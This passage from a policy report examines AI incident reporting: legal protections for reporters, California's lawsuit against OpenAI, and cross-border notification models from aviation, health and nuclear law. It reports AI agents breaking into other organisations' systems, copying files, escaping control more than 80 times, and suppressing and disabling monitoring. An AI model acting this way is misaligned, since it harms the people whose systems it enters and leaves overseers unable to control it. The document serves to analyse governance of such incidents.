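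The evidence that companies fear the consequences of reporting is mostly indirect. OpenAI disclosed that incidents had happened but was slower to share the details. Casar didn't get the logs, the AI Office wanted more than it had received, and Senator Blumenthal's office cited reports that OpenAI had restricted an independent audit. Fear of lawsuits would explain this behavior, but so would concern about publishing security flaws that others could use. OpenAI also published a technical report on Hugging Face and let an outside group investigate, which a company that cared only about liability would be unlikely to do.

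Anthropic's conduct is hard to reconcile with the view that the consequences explain most of the silence. It faced the same law and the same warnings from lawyers, yet it volunteered both of its cases, including the visa forms, which had harmed nobody and which nobody seemed likely to discover. Its reputation for caution is worth money, so openness may have hurt it less than it would hurt others. By October it had also seen OpenAI suffer for two months over incidents that other people had revealed. In the earlier formula, R had gone up for every developer, regardless of the law.

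These comparisons are weak evidence. Four of the seven cases involve OpenAI, so a pattern specific to its management could be mistaken for one common to AI developers. The timing of enforcement also makes the cases harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July cases before 2 August, when fines under Article 55 became possible, and the one known failure to file a formal report came after that date. The companies probably reported the July incidents because these were larger and harder to deny, and because they knew the AI Office would soon be able to ask about them. The sequence is therefore poor evidence that the threat of fines discouraged reporting.

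Press attention is a bigger problem for anyone trying to isolate the effect of the law. Hugging Face made its announcement before OpenAI's admission, the researchers published their article before the Commission's confirmation about the wiki, and the wiki story appeared six days before the email to Australia. OpenAI explained the timing of that email by saying it was checking the facts. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have written to Australia without the press coverage.

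The public record leaves out incidents that stayed hidden, which matter most for judging whether companies report them. According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, which Australia's security agencies had missed, because the incident at Hugging Face prompted it to search its old records. A developer that never made such a search would have nothing to report, so its record would look better than OpenAI's.

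## Whether legal protection makes people report

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other episodes in which the company's agents had acted without permission. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Lawyers who advise developers to keep quiet could cite the case as a strong example. Lawmakers can weaken that advice by limiting how reports may be used. Pilots and companies that share data on cyberattacks have had such protection for years, so there is some evidence on whether it leads people to report.

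### Six kinds of protection

If a developer tells a regulator that its agent copied files from the Portuguese freight company's server, the law can protect the developer in six ways, which vary greatly in strength.

| Protection | What it does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Officials may not show the report to outsiders | Officials use it to investigate and fine the developer |
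| Public-records exemption | Journalists and competitors can't get the report by asking the government for it | A court orders the developer to hand over its own copy |
| No admission of fault | Nobody may treat the act of reporting as a confession | Opponents use every fact in the report |
| Limit on use | Regulators, and sometimes courts, may not use the report as evidence against the developer | They prove the same facts from other evidence |
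| Reduced penalty | The fine is lower, or waived, because the developer came forward | The freight company sues |
| Immunity | Nobody covered by the promise can punish or sue the developer over the event | Only claims outside the promise go ahead |

Confidentiality is the most common protection, but it does little for a company that fears its regulator, because the regulator can still see the report. A limit on how the report may be used is much stronger but still falls well short of immunity. A regulator that can't use the report in court can usually read it, demand the server logs it mentions, and use those logs instead. Some laws also exclude any evidence that officials find by following up a report. This comes close to immunity, because the developer can argue that nobody would otherwise have asked for the logs.

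### What protects an AI report today

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act covers reports made under Article 55. It requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, particularly trade secrets and source code. It does not stop the AI Office from fining a company based on the company's own report, and one purpose of its confidentiality rules is to protect investigations.

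The Act offers something like a reduced penalty for self-reporting, but the provision favours the wrong companies. When national authorities set fines for breaches involving high-risk systems, Article 99 has them consider whether the company itself notified the infringement. Article 101, which governs fines on developers of general-purpose models, refers to the gravity and duration of the infringement and to commitments made under a code of practice, but not to self-reporting. The AI Office could still show leniency to a developer that came forward, but a maker of hiring software has firmer grounds to expect it than OpenAI does.

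According to act legal, a report under the Code of Practice is not an admission of wrongdoing. This might help a developer respond to press claims that it had confessed. But the Code is voluntary and can't bind a court, and a report must still describe the chain of events and the model's role in it. An opposing lawyer would quote those passages and wouldn't need to call the report an admission.

European confidentiality also covers only the copy that officials hold. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence to an injured person. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so the freight company couldn't use it, but a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could.

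American protections are similarly weak. The reporting section of California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, exempts reports from the state's public-records law. It also lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the sending office must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The section does not limit the use of reports in lawsuits or enforcement actions.

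Illinois law leaves developers more exposed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires a developer to report both to the state's emergency agency and directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under the Act. A developer that reports late therefore gives proof of its lateness to the office that can seek penalties for it. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue over breaches of its terms, but it expressly preserves all other legal remedies.

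New York has a similar arrangement, in which the attorney general enforces the law and there is no private right to sue, according to IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists wider access to incident reports among the law's improvements on California's. Other agencies and the public may welcome that, but it won't reassure developers who are nervous about reporting.

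### How California used OpenAI's disclosures

California claims in its complaint that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents into other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing amounts to a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

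Much of the material in California's case against OpenAI comes from the company itself. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number it hadn't made public and now the most quoted figure in the case. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that its internal agents could suppress and disable monitoring, and a research report it published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Other states have also used OpenAI's publications. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defines the incident partly by reference to the company's blog post about it.

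A developer that stays silent can also be sued if the facts come out. In the same complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. In Canada, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

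It isn't clear, either, that disclosure caused the California suit. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so the state would have known about the central event even if OpenAI had disclosed nothing. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, and this suit doesn't name them. OpenAI's disclosures probably broadened the case from one attack to a pattern of 80.

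No existing reporting protection would have prevented the suit. The state's own officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the SB 53 threshold, so the law's confidentiality protection didn't apply. Even if it had, it would only have shielded the report from public-records requests, and the Attorney General could still have read it.

The state asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total for the two named defendants is $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests its models. These demands are more threatening, and a cap on fines for companies that report would not limit them.

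Private claims are at an earlier stage. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). Companies whose servers an agent entered could also try to sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they lost at least $5,000. They would have to show that the access was intentional, and whether a developer "intends" what its agent does on its own is an open question. The developer's internal report would be an obvious source of evidence about intent.

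### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but the warning had gone only to that airline's own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of describing their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, the space agency, which had no power over them. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which works like this:

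1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of anything they think compromised safety. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. Analysts at NASA, mostly retired pilots and controllers, read it. If they see a hazard that needs fixing, they alert the FAA or the airport without naming the reporter.
3. The analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back, and keep no copy of the name.
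4. NASA removes other identifying details and adds selected reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA learns of the error some other way, the pilot produces the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

The waiver applies only if the pilot reported within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents, and events showing that a pilot isn't fit to fly don't qualify. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Separately, an FAA regulation bars the agency from using any other report as evidence against the person who sent it.

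NASA's aviation incident reporting system has received roughly two million reports since 1976, and about 100,000 a year recently, mostly from people who had no duty to report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator, and attribute much of pilots' trust in it to the fact that NASA doesn't regulate airlines. They add that regulators can have a reason to discourage reports, because a large number of incidents may make the regulator look bad.

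The system's trigger for reporting is very vague, since "anything that compromised safety" is a matter of opinion, but this doesn't seem to put anyone off. The consequences of reporting are exact, and a pilot can read the conditions in a few minutes and know whether the waiver will apply. For the dispute over wording, the aviation record suggests that people who report their own mistakes care more about certainty over the consequences than about an exact trigger.

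The waiver also gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which is strongest when someone else, such as a controller watching the radar, may have noticed the error. The 100,000 reports are therefore a poor guide to how many errors happen, and the system probably works better for errors that others can detect.

European aviation law requires people to report and protects them when they do. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain events to their employer or the authority within 72 hours, and an employer that receives such a report has another 72 hours to pass it on. A separate regulation lists the events in detail, and people may report anything else voluntarily. National databases don't record names. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent infringements that they know about only because someone reported them, and employers may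 not punish staff for reporting. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", and national criminal law still takes precedence, so a prosecutor can sometimes act where the aviation authority can't.

The American system is the more useful test of whether protection makes people report, because it has no general duty to report that could account for the results. It shows that protection alone can bring in large numbers of reports, but not that it would do the same for companies, because the waiver applies to individuals facing modest penalties.

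The FAA has a programme for airlines that replaces the fine with a letter if the violation was inadvertent and the airline discloses it promptly, before the FAA has found out another way, stops it at once and agrees a lasting fix. This is a closer model for an AI developer, but it does not protect airlines from lawsuits by passengers.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. People seem to report nearly everything when they have nothing to fear from reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA, and pilots are not blamed for these collisions. Under Germany's data-protection act, a regulator may not use a data breach notification to fine the company that sent it unless the company agrees. Even with this protection, German companies report far fewer breaches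 per capita than Dutch ones.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The United States tried protection on companies with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It encourages firms to share "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, with one another and with the government. Sharing is voluntary, and the protections are about as complete as any in American law:

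- Nobody can sue a company for sharing indicators in the way the Act sets out.
- Competitors who exchange them don't break antitrust law.
- The government can't release them under public-records laws, and regulators can't base enforcement on them.
- A company that shares a document doesn't lose the right to withhold it from opponents in court, which lawyers call privilege.

Companies were slow to use the law. In June 2018, Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators to the Department of Homeland Security through its automated channel. The department increased its own sharing with private entities from 300,000 indicators and defensive measures in 2017 to 12 million in 2020, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025).

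The number of indicators going through the automated channel then fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the number of participants dropped from 304 to 135, according to a September 2024 report by the department's inspector general. The inspector general blamed the fall largely on one federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and criticised the lack of any strategy for recruiting participants. The legal protections stayed the same throughout, so they don't explain the earlier rise or the fall.

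A better test came when the Act expired on 30 September 2025, the day before a government shutdown began. Congress restored it in November, let it lapse again for a few days around the start of February 2026, and then renewed it to the end of September. If sharing depended entirely on the Act's protections, it should have fallen sharply in the autumn. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the effect on real-world sharing "appears to have been limited".

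One weakness of this test is that Congress was widely expected to revive the law, so a company that went on sharing in October took only a small risk. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, which removed that risk. A permanent repeal might have had a much larger effect.

Industry groups think legal protection speeds up sharing. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations told Congress in a letter on 1 November 2026 that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". A stopgap funding law keeps the Act in force only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate has not agreed. Federal News Network's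 *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who wants free-speech safeguards in any renewal, as the main obstacle.

Companies value the Act for its legal certainty, but it has had four expiry dates in fifteen months. A clause in the Act limits the damage by protecting anything a company shares while the Act is in force, even after it expires. An AI law would need the same clause, because a lawsuit over an incident can easily start years after the report.

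The 2015 Act would do little for a developer whose agent broke into the freight company. It prevents lawsuits over sharing information, so the developer could probably send the freight company technical details of the attack without being sued for sending them, but the freight company could still sue over the break-in. The Act mostly serves companies that attackers have targeted, which have done nothing wrong and want to warn others. If even those companies used it sparingly, developers with something to hide can't be expected to use it more.

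### Who pays for the protection

The main objection to protecting reporters is that it harms others. If the developer's report can't be used against it, the freight company may have no way to prove what happened, because the developer holds the logs. A careless company could also file reports just to protect itself and go on being careless.

In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, through the programme for airlines, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on dozens of its aircraft. An FAA supervisor then let it keep flying them for several days. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. The programme's rules already excluded what Southwest did, because they require an airline to stop a violation at once. The case is therefore mainly a warning about supervisors who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

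One reply from those who favour protection is that it should cover the report but not the event it describes. If the law only limits how the report can be used, the freight company can still sue and make the developer produce its logs. It loses only a document that might never have existed without the protection. This reply is convincing for such a law, but it fails if the law also excludes evidence found by following up the report, because that could be nearly all the evidence in an AI case.

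Another reply is that protected reports help victims, many of whom would otherwise never learn that anything had happened to them. This is only true if somebody tells them. NASA's system doesn't require this, and it hardly needs to, because a pilot's near miss usually leaves no victim, whereas an intrusion does. A protection for AI developers would be much easier to defend if it applied only to those who had also told the victim.

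Lawsuits are also a source of information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the California case might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not being settled first. Discovery might still get more information from OpenAI than a year of voluntary reports. A lawmaker who gave full immunity in exchange for reports would lose this source and depend on the quality of the reports.

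Some proposals would grant immunity in exchange for even less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would free a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill doesn't require the developer to report any incidents, so it would cut off victims' claims without giving officials any of the information that might justify doing so.

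### A few large developers

Since a report about a frontier model can rarely be anonymous, confidentiality protects AI companies less than it protects pilots, and limits on how the report can be used matter more. Pilots also risk their own lives when they fly unsafely, whereas the harm from an escaped AI agent falls mostly on people outside the company. The FAA can remove a pilot's fear of suspension by waiving the penalty, but no single regulator can remove a developer's fear of legal action by fifty state attorneys general, lawsuits from victims and a falling share price.

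Protection might work better for the people inside these companies. An engineer who notices that an agent has left its test environment is in roughly the same position as an aircraft mechanic who finds a loose panel. The Illinois Act forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who tell officials about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but it doesn't set up a way for engineers to report routine problems, including their own mistakes. A body with no power to fine anyone could receive those reports, as NASA does for aviation. With only a few employers, though, an engineer's manager might well guess who had written a report.

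Near misses are the other promising case. If an agent tried to reach a hospital's computers and failed, nobody has a claim for damages, so limiting how the developer's report can be used takes nothing from a victim. Many of OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control may be near misses, but the public can't tell because the company has described so few of them.

The FAA's conditions for airlines give a fair idea of who would earn leniency for incidents that did cause harm. OpenAI wouldn't have qualified for the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI admitted its part. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal incident before anyone there had noticed it, but it waited a month, which was not prompt. Anthropic would probably have qualified for its visa forms, and perhaps for its three break-ins, depending on how long it had known about them. Regulators would have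 given up little in 2026 by offering leniency on those terms, and the offer would have given OpenAI a reason to write to Australia in August.

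## Passing incident reports from one country's authorities to another's

A developer that reports an incident usually tells one authority, but the people who most need the report may work for another government. California's law lets officials share a developer's report with other state and federal bodies but doesn't mention foreign governments, so even a prompt and complete report to California about an incident at a Canadian hospital could never reach anyone in Canada.

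### Why an authority might keep a report to itself

Officials have little to fear from lawsuits, but they have other reasons to be reluctant to share incident reports. A regulator learns most of what it knows about unreleased models from the companies that build them. If the AI Office sent a developer's report to US authorities and the text later surfaced in a lawsuit, the developer would probably disclose less in its next report.

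An intelligence agency worries that sharing an incident report could reveal its methods. Suppose it learns from intercepted messages that a foreign military is using a commercial chatbot to write propaganda. If it warns a dozen other countries, the foreign military may work out that someone is reading its messages.

Governments also protect their own companies. If an American official tells Australia about a failure at an American developer, Australia has a reason to restrict that developer's products. In early 2025, Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy concerns, and Australia banned it from government devices over security concerns. A government that expects such restrictions has a motive to wait to report an incident until its own company has finished investigating.

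In the earlier arithmetic, F is zero for a government, since nobody fines a state for failing to pass on an AI incident. A government therefore shares a report if q × R > C, where R is the goodwill it loses abroad if it is found to have withheld the report and C includes the damage to its own companies. R is larger when countries need each other's reports. The next epidemic could start anywhere, so every health ministry gains from a system in which everyone reports. By contrast, frontier AI developers are mostly in the United States and China. Canada and Kenya have few frontier incidents to report in return, so the United States risks less by telling them nothing, though it may still care about its companies' access to their markets.

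### The channels that exist

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, looked at how governments alert each other to AI incidents. They concluded that, as of April 2026, the existing channels were either binding but built for other purposes or about AI but voluntary, so no international channel was both mandatory and specific to AI.

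| Channel | What passes between authorities | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A national authority tells the Commission of every serious incident, immediately | Binding, but with no systems to cover until December 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer tells national authorities "as appropriate"; Article 55 does not require the AI Office to forward anything | Binding on the developer only |
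| AI Act, countries outside the EU | The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators | A permission, with conditions |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States exchange "relevant and useful information", "as appropriate" | Binding on states that ratify it |
| OECD common reporting framework (2025) | A shared list of what an incident report should contain | Voluntary |
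| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Research and testing methods | Voluntary |
| Agreements between two countries | Usually information about models' capabilities and risks | Mostly non-binding memoranda |

If the developer in the Portuguese freight company's case reports only to the AI Office, the authorities in Lisbon will learn about the copied files only if the AI Office decides to tell them.

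An official in Brussels who wanted to send Ottawa a Canadian company's incident report would have to consult Article 78 of the AI Act. It allows officials to share confidential information with a foreign regulator where necessary, provided that the two sides have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. No arrangement covering AI incident reports seems to be public. The article's confidentiality rules don't affect the sending of warnings, so the official could probably send Ottawa a short alert without the trade secrets. However, a cautious official might well send neither the alert nor the full report.

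The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, contains a firmer duty. Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. When the incident concerns several member states, the authority that receives the report must inform the others. But the victim files the report, so the Belgian hospital whose records an agent destroyed would have to report the attack, possibly without knowing that an AI agent had carried it out. The duty to inform other countries also applies only within the EU.

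The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 items of information about an AI incident, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who adopts it. A shared list is useful because existing records are hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two public databases of AI incidents and found only six data fields in common. Neither database could show how severe an incident was. If Japan and Brazil both used the OECD's list, each could read the other's reports, but the framework doesn't oblige either to send any.

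The institutes that governments set up to test advanced models formed an international network in November 2024, with ten founding members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members mostly compare ways of testing models, and they have no duty to pass on incident reports. The British and American institutes also signed a memorandum in April 2024, in which they planned to test models jointly and share information on their risks, but it doesn't require them to pass on incident reports either.

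Outside the EU, no AI law seems to require the government of the country where an agent was built to notify the government of the country where it did damage. A lawyer might instead cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. It is unsettled whether a break-in by a company's agent counts as such a violation, and the duty would apply only if the host government knew about the break-in.

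### A proposal for deciding which incidents cross borders

Gomez and colleagues have drafted a flowchart meant to help governments decide when an AI incident needs an international response. The assessor goes through eight criteria in order and ends with one of three results. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" means sending information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action. The team chose the criteria from 27 candidates drawn from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other industries.

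| Criterion | If the answer is yes | Data needed, and who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Continue | Logs linking the system to the event: the developer or the product's operator |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue | What the system was used for: its operator |
| 3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? | Escalate | Conversations, security of the weights, control of the model: the developer |
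| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Judge the related incidents as one | Records from several developers: nobody has them all |
| 5. Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Injuries, losses and outages: victims, hospitals, regulators |
| 6. Does the harm's spread need international coordination? | Escalate or alert | Where the model is in use, and how well each country can respond: scattered |
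| 7. Does permanent harm have effects in other countries? | Escalate | Long-term consequences, which may take years to appear |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could recur elsewhere? | Alert | Internal records: the developer |

The third criterion departs most from existing law, because it requires no harm. It applies if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also applies if someone has taken a dangerous model's weights and nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained, or if the developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. Under California's law, stolen weights become reportable only once somebody dies or is injured, but a developer that knows its weights were stolen may never learn what the thief did with them.

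Gomez and colleagues describe a detection asymmetry in which the developer sees the early danger, while hospitals, police forces and victims see the harm, often without knowing that a model contributed to it. A duty that begins with confirmed harm therefore depends on the developer, which is least able to confirm the harm and has the least reason to look for it.

The fourth criterion covers incidents that look trivial individually. Related incidents count together if they share a cause and fall within a set period, roughly 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of product or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. The idea comes from EU rules that require banks to add up small computer failures with the same apparent cause over six months. A bank can do this with its own records, but a single AI developer can reliably spot only the shared technical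 faults. Identifying the rest would require a central body that sees everyone's reports.

The team tested the flowchart on ten real incidents, which produced five results of "escalate", two of "alert" and three of "discard". It worked well for a single dramatic event, such as the hacking campaign in which state-linked attackers used Claude, but less well for slow and diffuse harm. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no starting date and affects every country where people use ChatGPT. It would count as an international incident permanently or not at all, and in the second case nobody would notice it getting worse. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm as financial regulators treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and reporting when the rate rises above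 it.

Some incidents would be missed even if every developer shared its records. The test set included four linked Russian influence operations, three of which left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the four operations. Some of the authorities best placed to notice such incidents therefore have the most to lose by revealing what they know.

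The proposal also has weaknesses. Its severity scale failed on both of the psychological cases, which reached "escalate" only because the harm had spread across borders. Its stated scope excludes no field of use, yet the team discarded a case of military targeting from the test as out of scope. The new terms "expert-level assistance" and "significant uplift" leave as much to judgment as "serious" does. The flowchart shows when to escalate an incident but not who should receive the report, because the team left open which institutions would run it.

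The flowchart also addresses a narrower question than the one Australia faced in September. The Medicare breach did harm in one country and had stopped spreading, so the flowchart would most likely lead to an alert, based on how close the agent came to patient records. Australia needed a simpler rule that whoever learns that an agent has entered a country's computers must tell that country.

### A decision chart for disease outbreaks

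The International Health Regulations of 1969 required countries to report diseases on a precise list, which by 2002 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When a new pneumonia, later named SARS, began to spread in southern China in November 2002, the Regulations did not require China to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), and China did so only in February 2003.

States adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005, which now bind 196 countries. Each country must notify WHO of any event that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that this duty covers unexpected or unusual events whatever their source, including chemical and radiological ones.

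That trigger is as open-textured as anything in AI law, so the drafters attached a decision chart, known as Annex 2. As *Global Public Health Security* describes it, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

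Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO of an event if it answers yes to at least two of the assessment questions. Even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza is always notifiable, without those questions. The country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO. The EU's Code of Practice sets no equivalent limit for assessment, so a developer can investigate for weeks before the reporting deadline starts to run.

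Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether officials in different countries read the chart in the same way. They asked the national offices that handle notifications to apply it to ten invented events and compared the answers with those of an expert panel. For events that the experts thought notifiable, about four in five offices agreed. For events that the experts thought not notifiable, the offices split roughly in half. These results fit Hart's distinction between a rule's settled core and its uncertain edge, although even in the plain cases about one office in five would not have notified.

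Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues point out in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* that the comparison rested on only nine events. They applied the chart themselves to 175 past outbreaks and other emerging-disease events, and had a panel of experts judge which had been of international concern.

| | Experts: of international concern | Experts: not of international concern |
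|---|---|---|
| Chart: notify | 44 | 80 |
| Chart: don't notify | 2 | 49 |

The chart missed only two of the 46 events that mattered, but it produced 80 unnecessary notifications. Edelstein and colleagues found this acceptable as long as the total number of notifications stays low, and suggested stricter definitions of "serious" and "unusual". The test somewhat overstates how well the chart works in practice, because a researcher looking back at an old outbreak has more information than an official in its first week and doesn't have to consult a minister.

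In practice, the volume of reports has been low. Between 2007 and the end of 2011, WHO's secure website carried 24 events reported by the United States, half of them linked to influenza, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. The others included an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood-thinning drug, neither of which a list of diseases would have covered.

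### What delays the officials

Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, asked the same national offices what affects how promptly they notify WHO. The survey ran in October and November 2019, weeks before the first reports of COVID-19, and representatives of 121 countries answered at least part of it.

| Factor affecting timely notification | Share of respondents |
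|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information, such as passing it to other countries | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's public image | 40% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |

Uncertainty over how to report and concern over WHO's use of reports tie for first place, and they correspond to the two explanations people give for companies' silence. The uncertainty is surprising, because 93% of the respondents said they knew their duties mostly or entirely, and the Regulations come with a chart, a guide and a course. The Regulations also restrict when WHO may share a country's report with other governments, essentially to cases where the disease is spreading internationally or the danger calls for immediate action, but this exact wording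 evidently hasn't removed the fear that reports will be passed on.

Over 35% of respondents said that other ministries must clear a notification before it goes out. Most offices said they usually notify between 24 and 48 hours after deciding that an event is notifiable, and another 28% said they take 48 to 72. The legal limit is 24 hours, so many countries seem to miss the deadline routinely even though it is exact, and they face no penalty for this. Only 5% admitted ever deciding not to notify, and one of them gave "maybe fear of its impact" as a reason. The real share could be higher, since the survey was voluntary and WHO had commissioned it.

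Fear of losing trade and tourism came lower in the table than one might expect, but it is well founded. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain and other countries had banned flights from southern Africa. WHO had advised against this kind of ban. The Regulations require such measures to rest on scientific evidence, and a country taking them must explain itself to WHO within 48 hours, but nobody can make it lift them. Rules that limit how others may react give little reassurance to a country deciding whether to report unless they can be enforced.

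Amendments to the Regulations took effect in September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps countries carry out their duties but may not punish anyone. They also require each country to name a national authority to coordinate the Regulations at home, as Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) note in *Exercise Crystal*. This authority might help the 41% who lack the authority to notify, if it can overrule other ministries. The United States rejected the amendments, so they don't bind it.

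The Regulations also settle who receives a message, because each country must have an office that WHO can reach at any time. WHO's western Pacific branch tests this in a yearly exercise. Goddard and colleagues found that an average of 99% of the offices could be reached by email between 2008 and 2024. By contrast, OpenAI's email to Canberra was left for 35 hours in a mailbox meant for tips from the public.

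### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The duty to notify applies when an accident causes, or is likely to cause, a release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). As Gomez and colleagues observe, an accident can be disastrous at home without triggering the duty, and the seven-level scale used to rate nuclear accidents does not affect whether it applies.

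Much of the rest of the convention is exact. It lists the kinds of facility and activity it covers and eight items of information to report, from the time and place of the accident to the weather forecast. Every country must name a contact point that is available around the clock. But the convention sets no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance", and the country where the accident happened decides whether its release qualifies.

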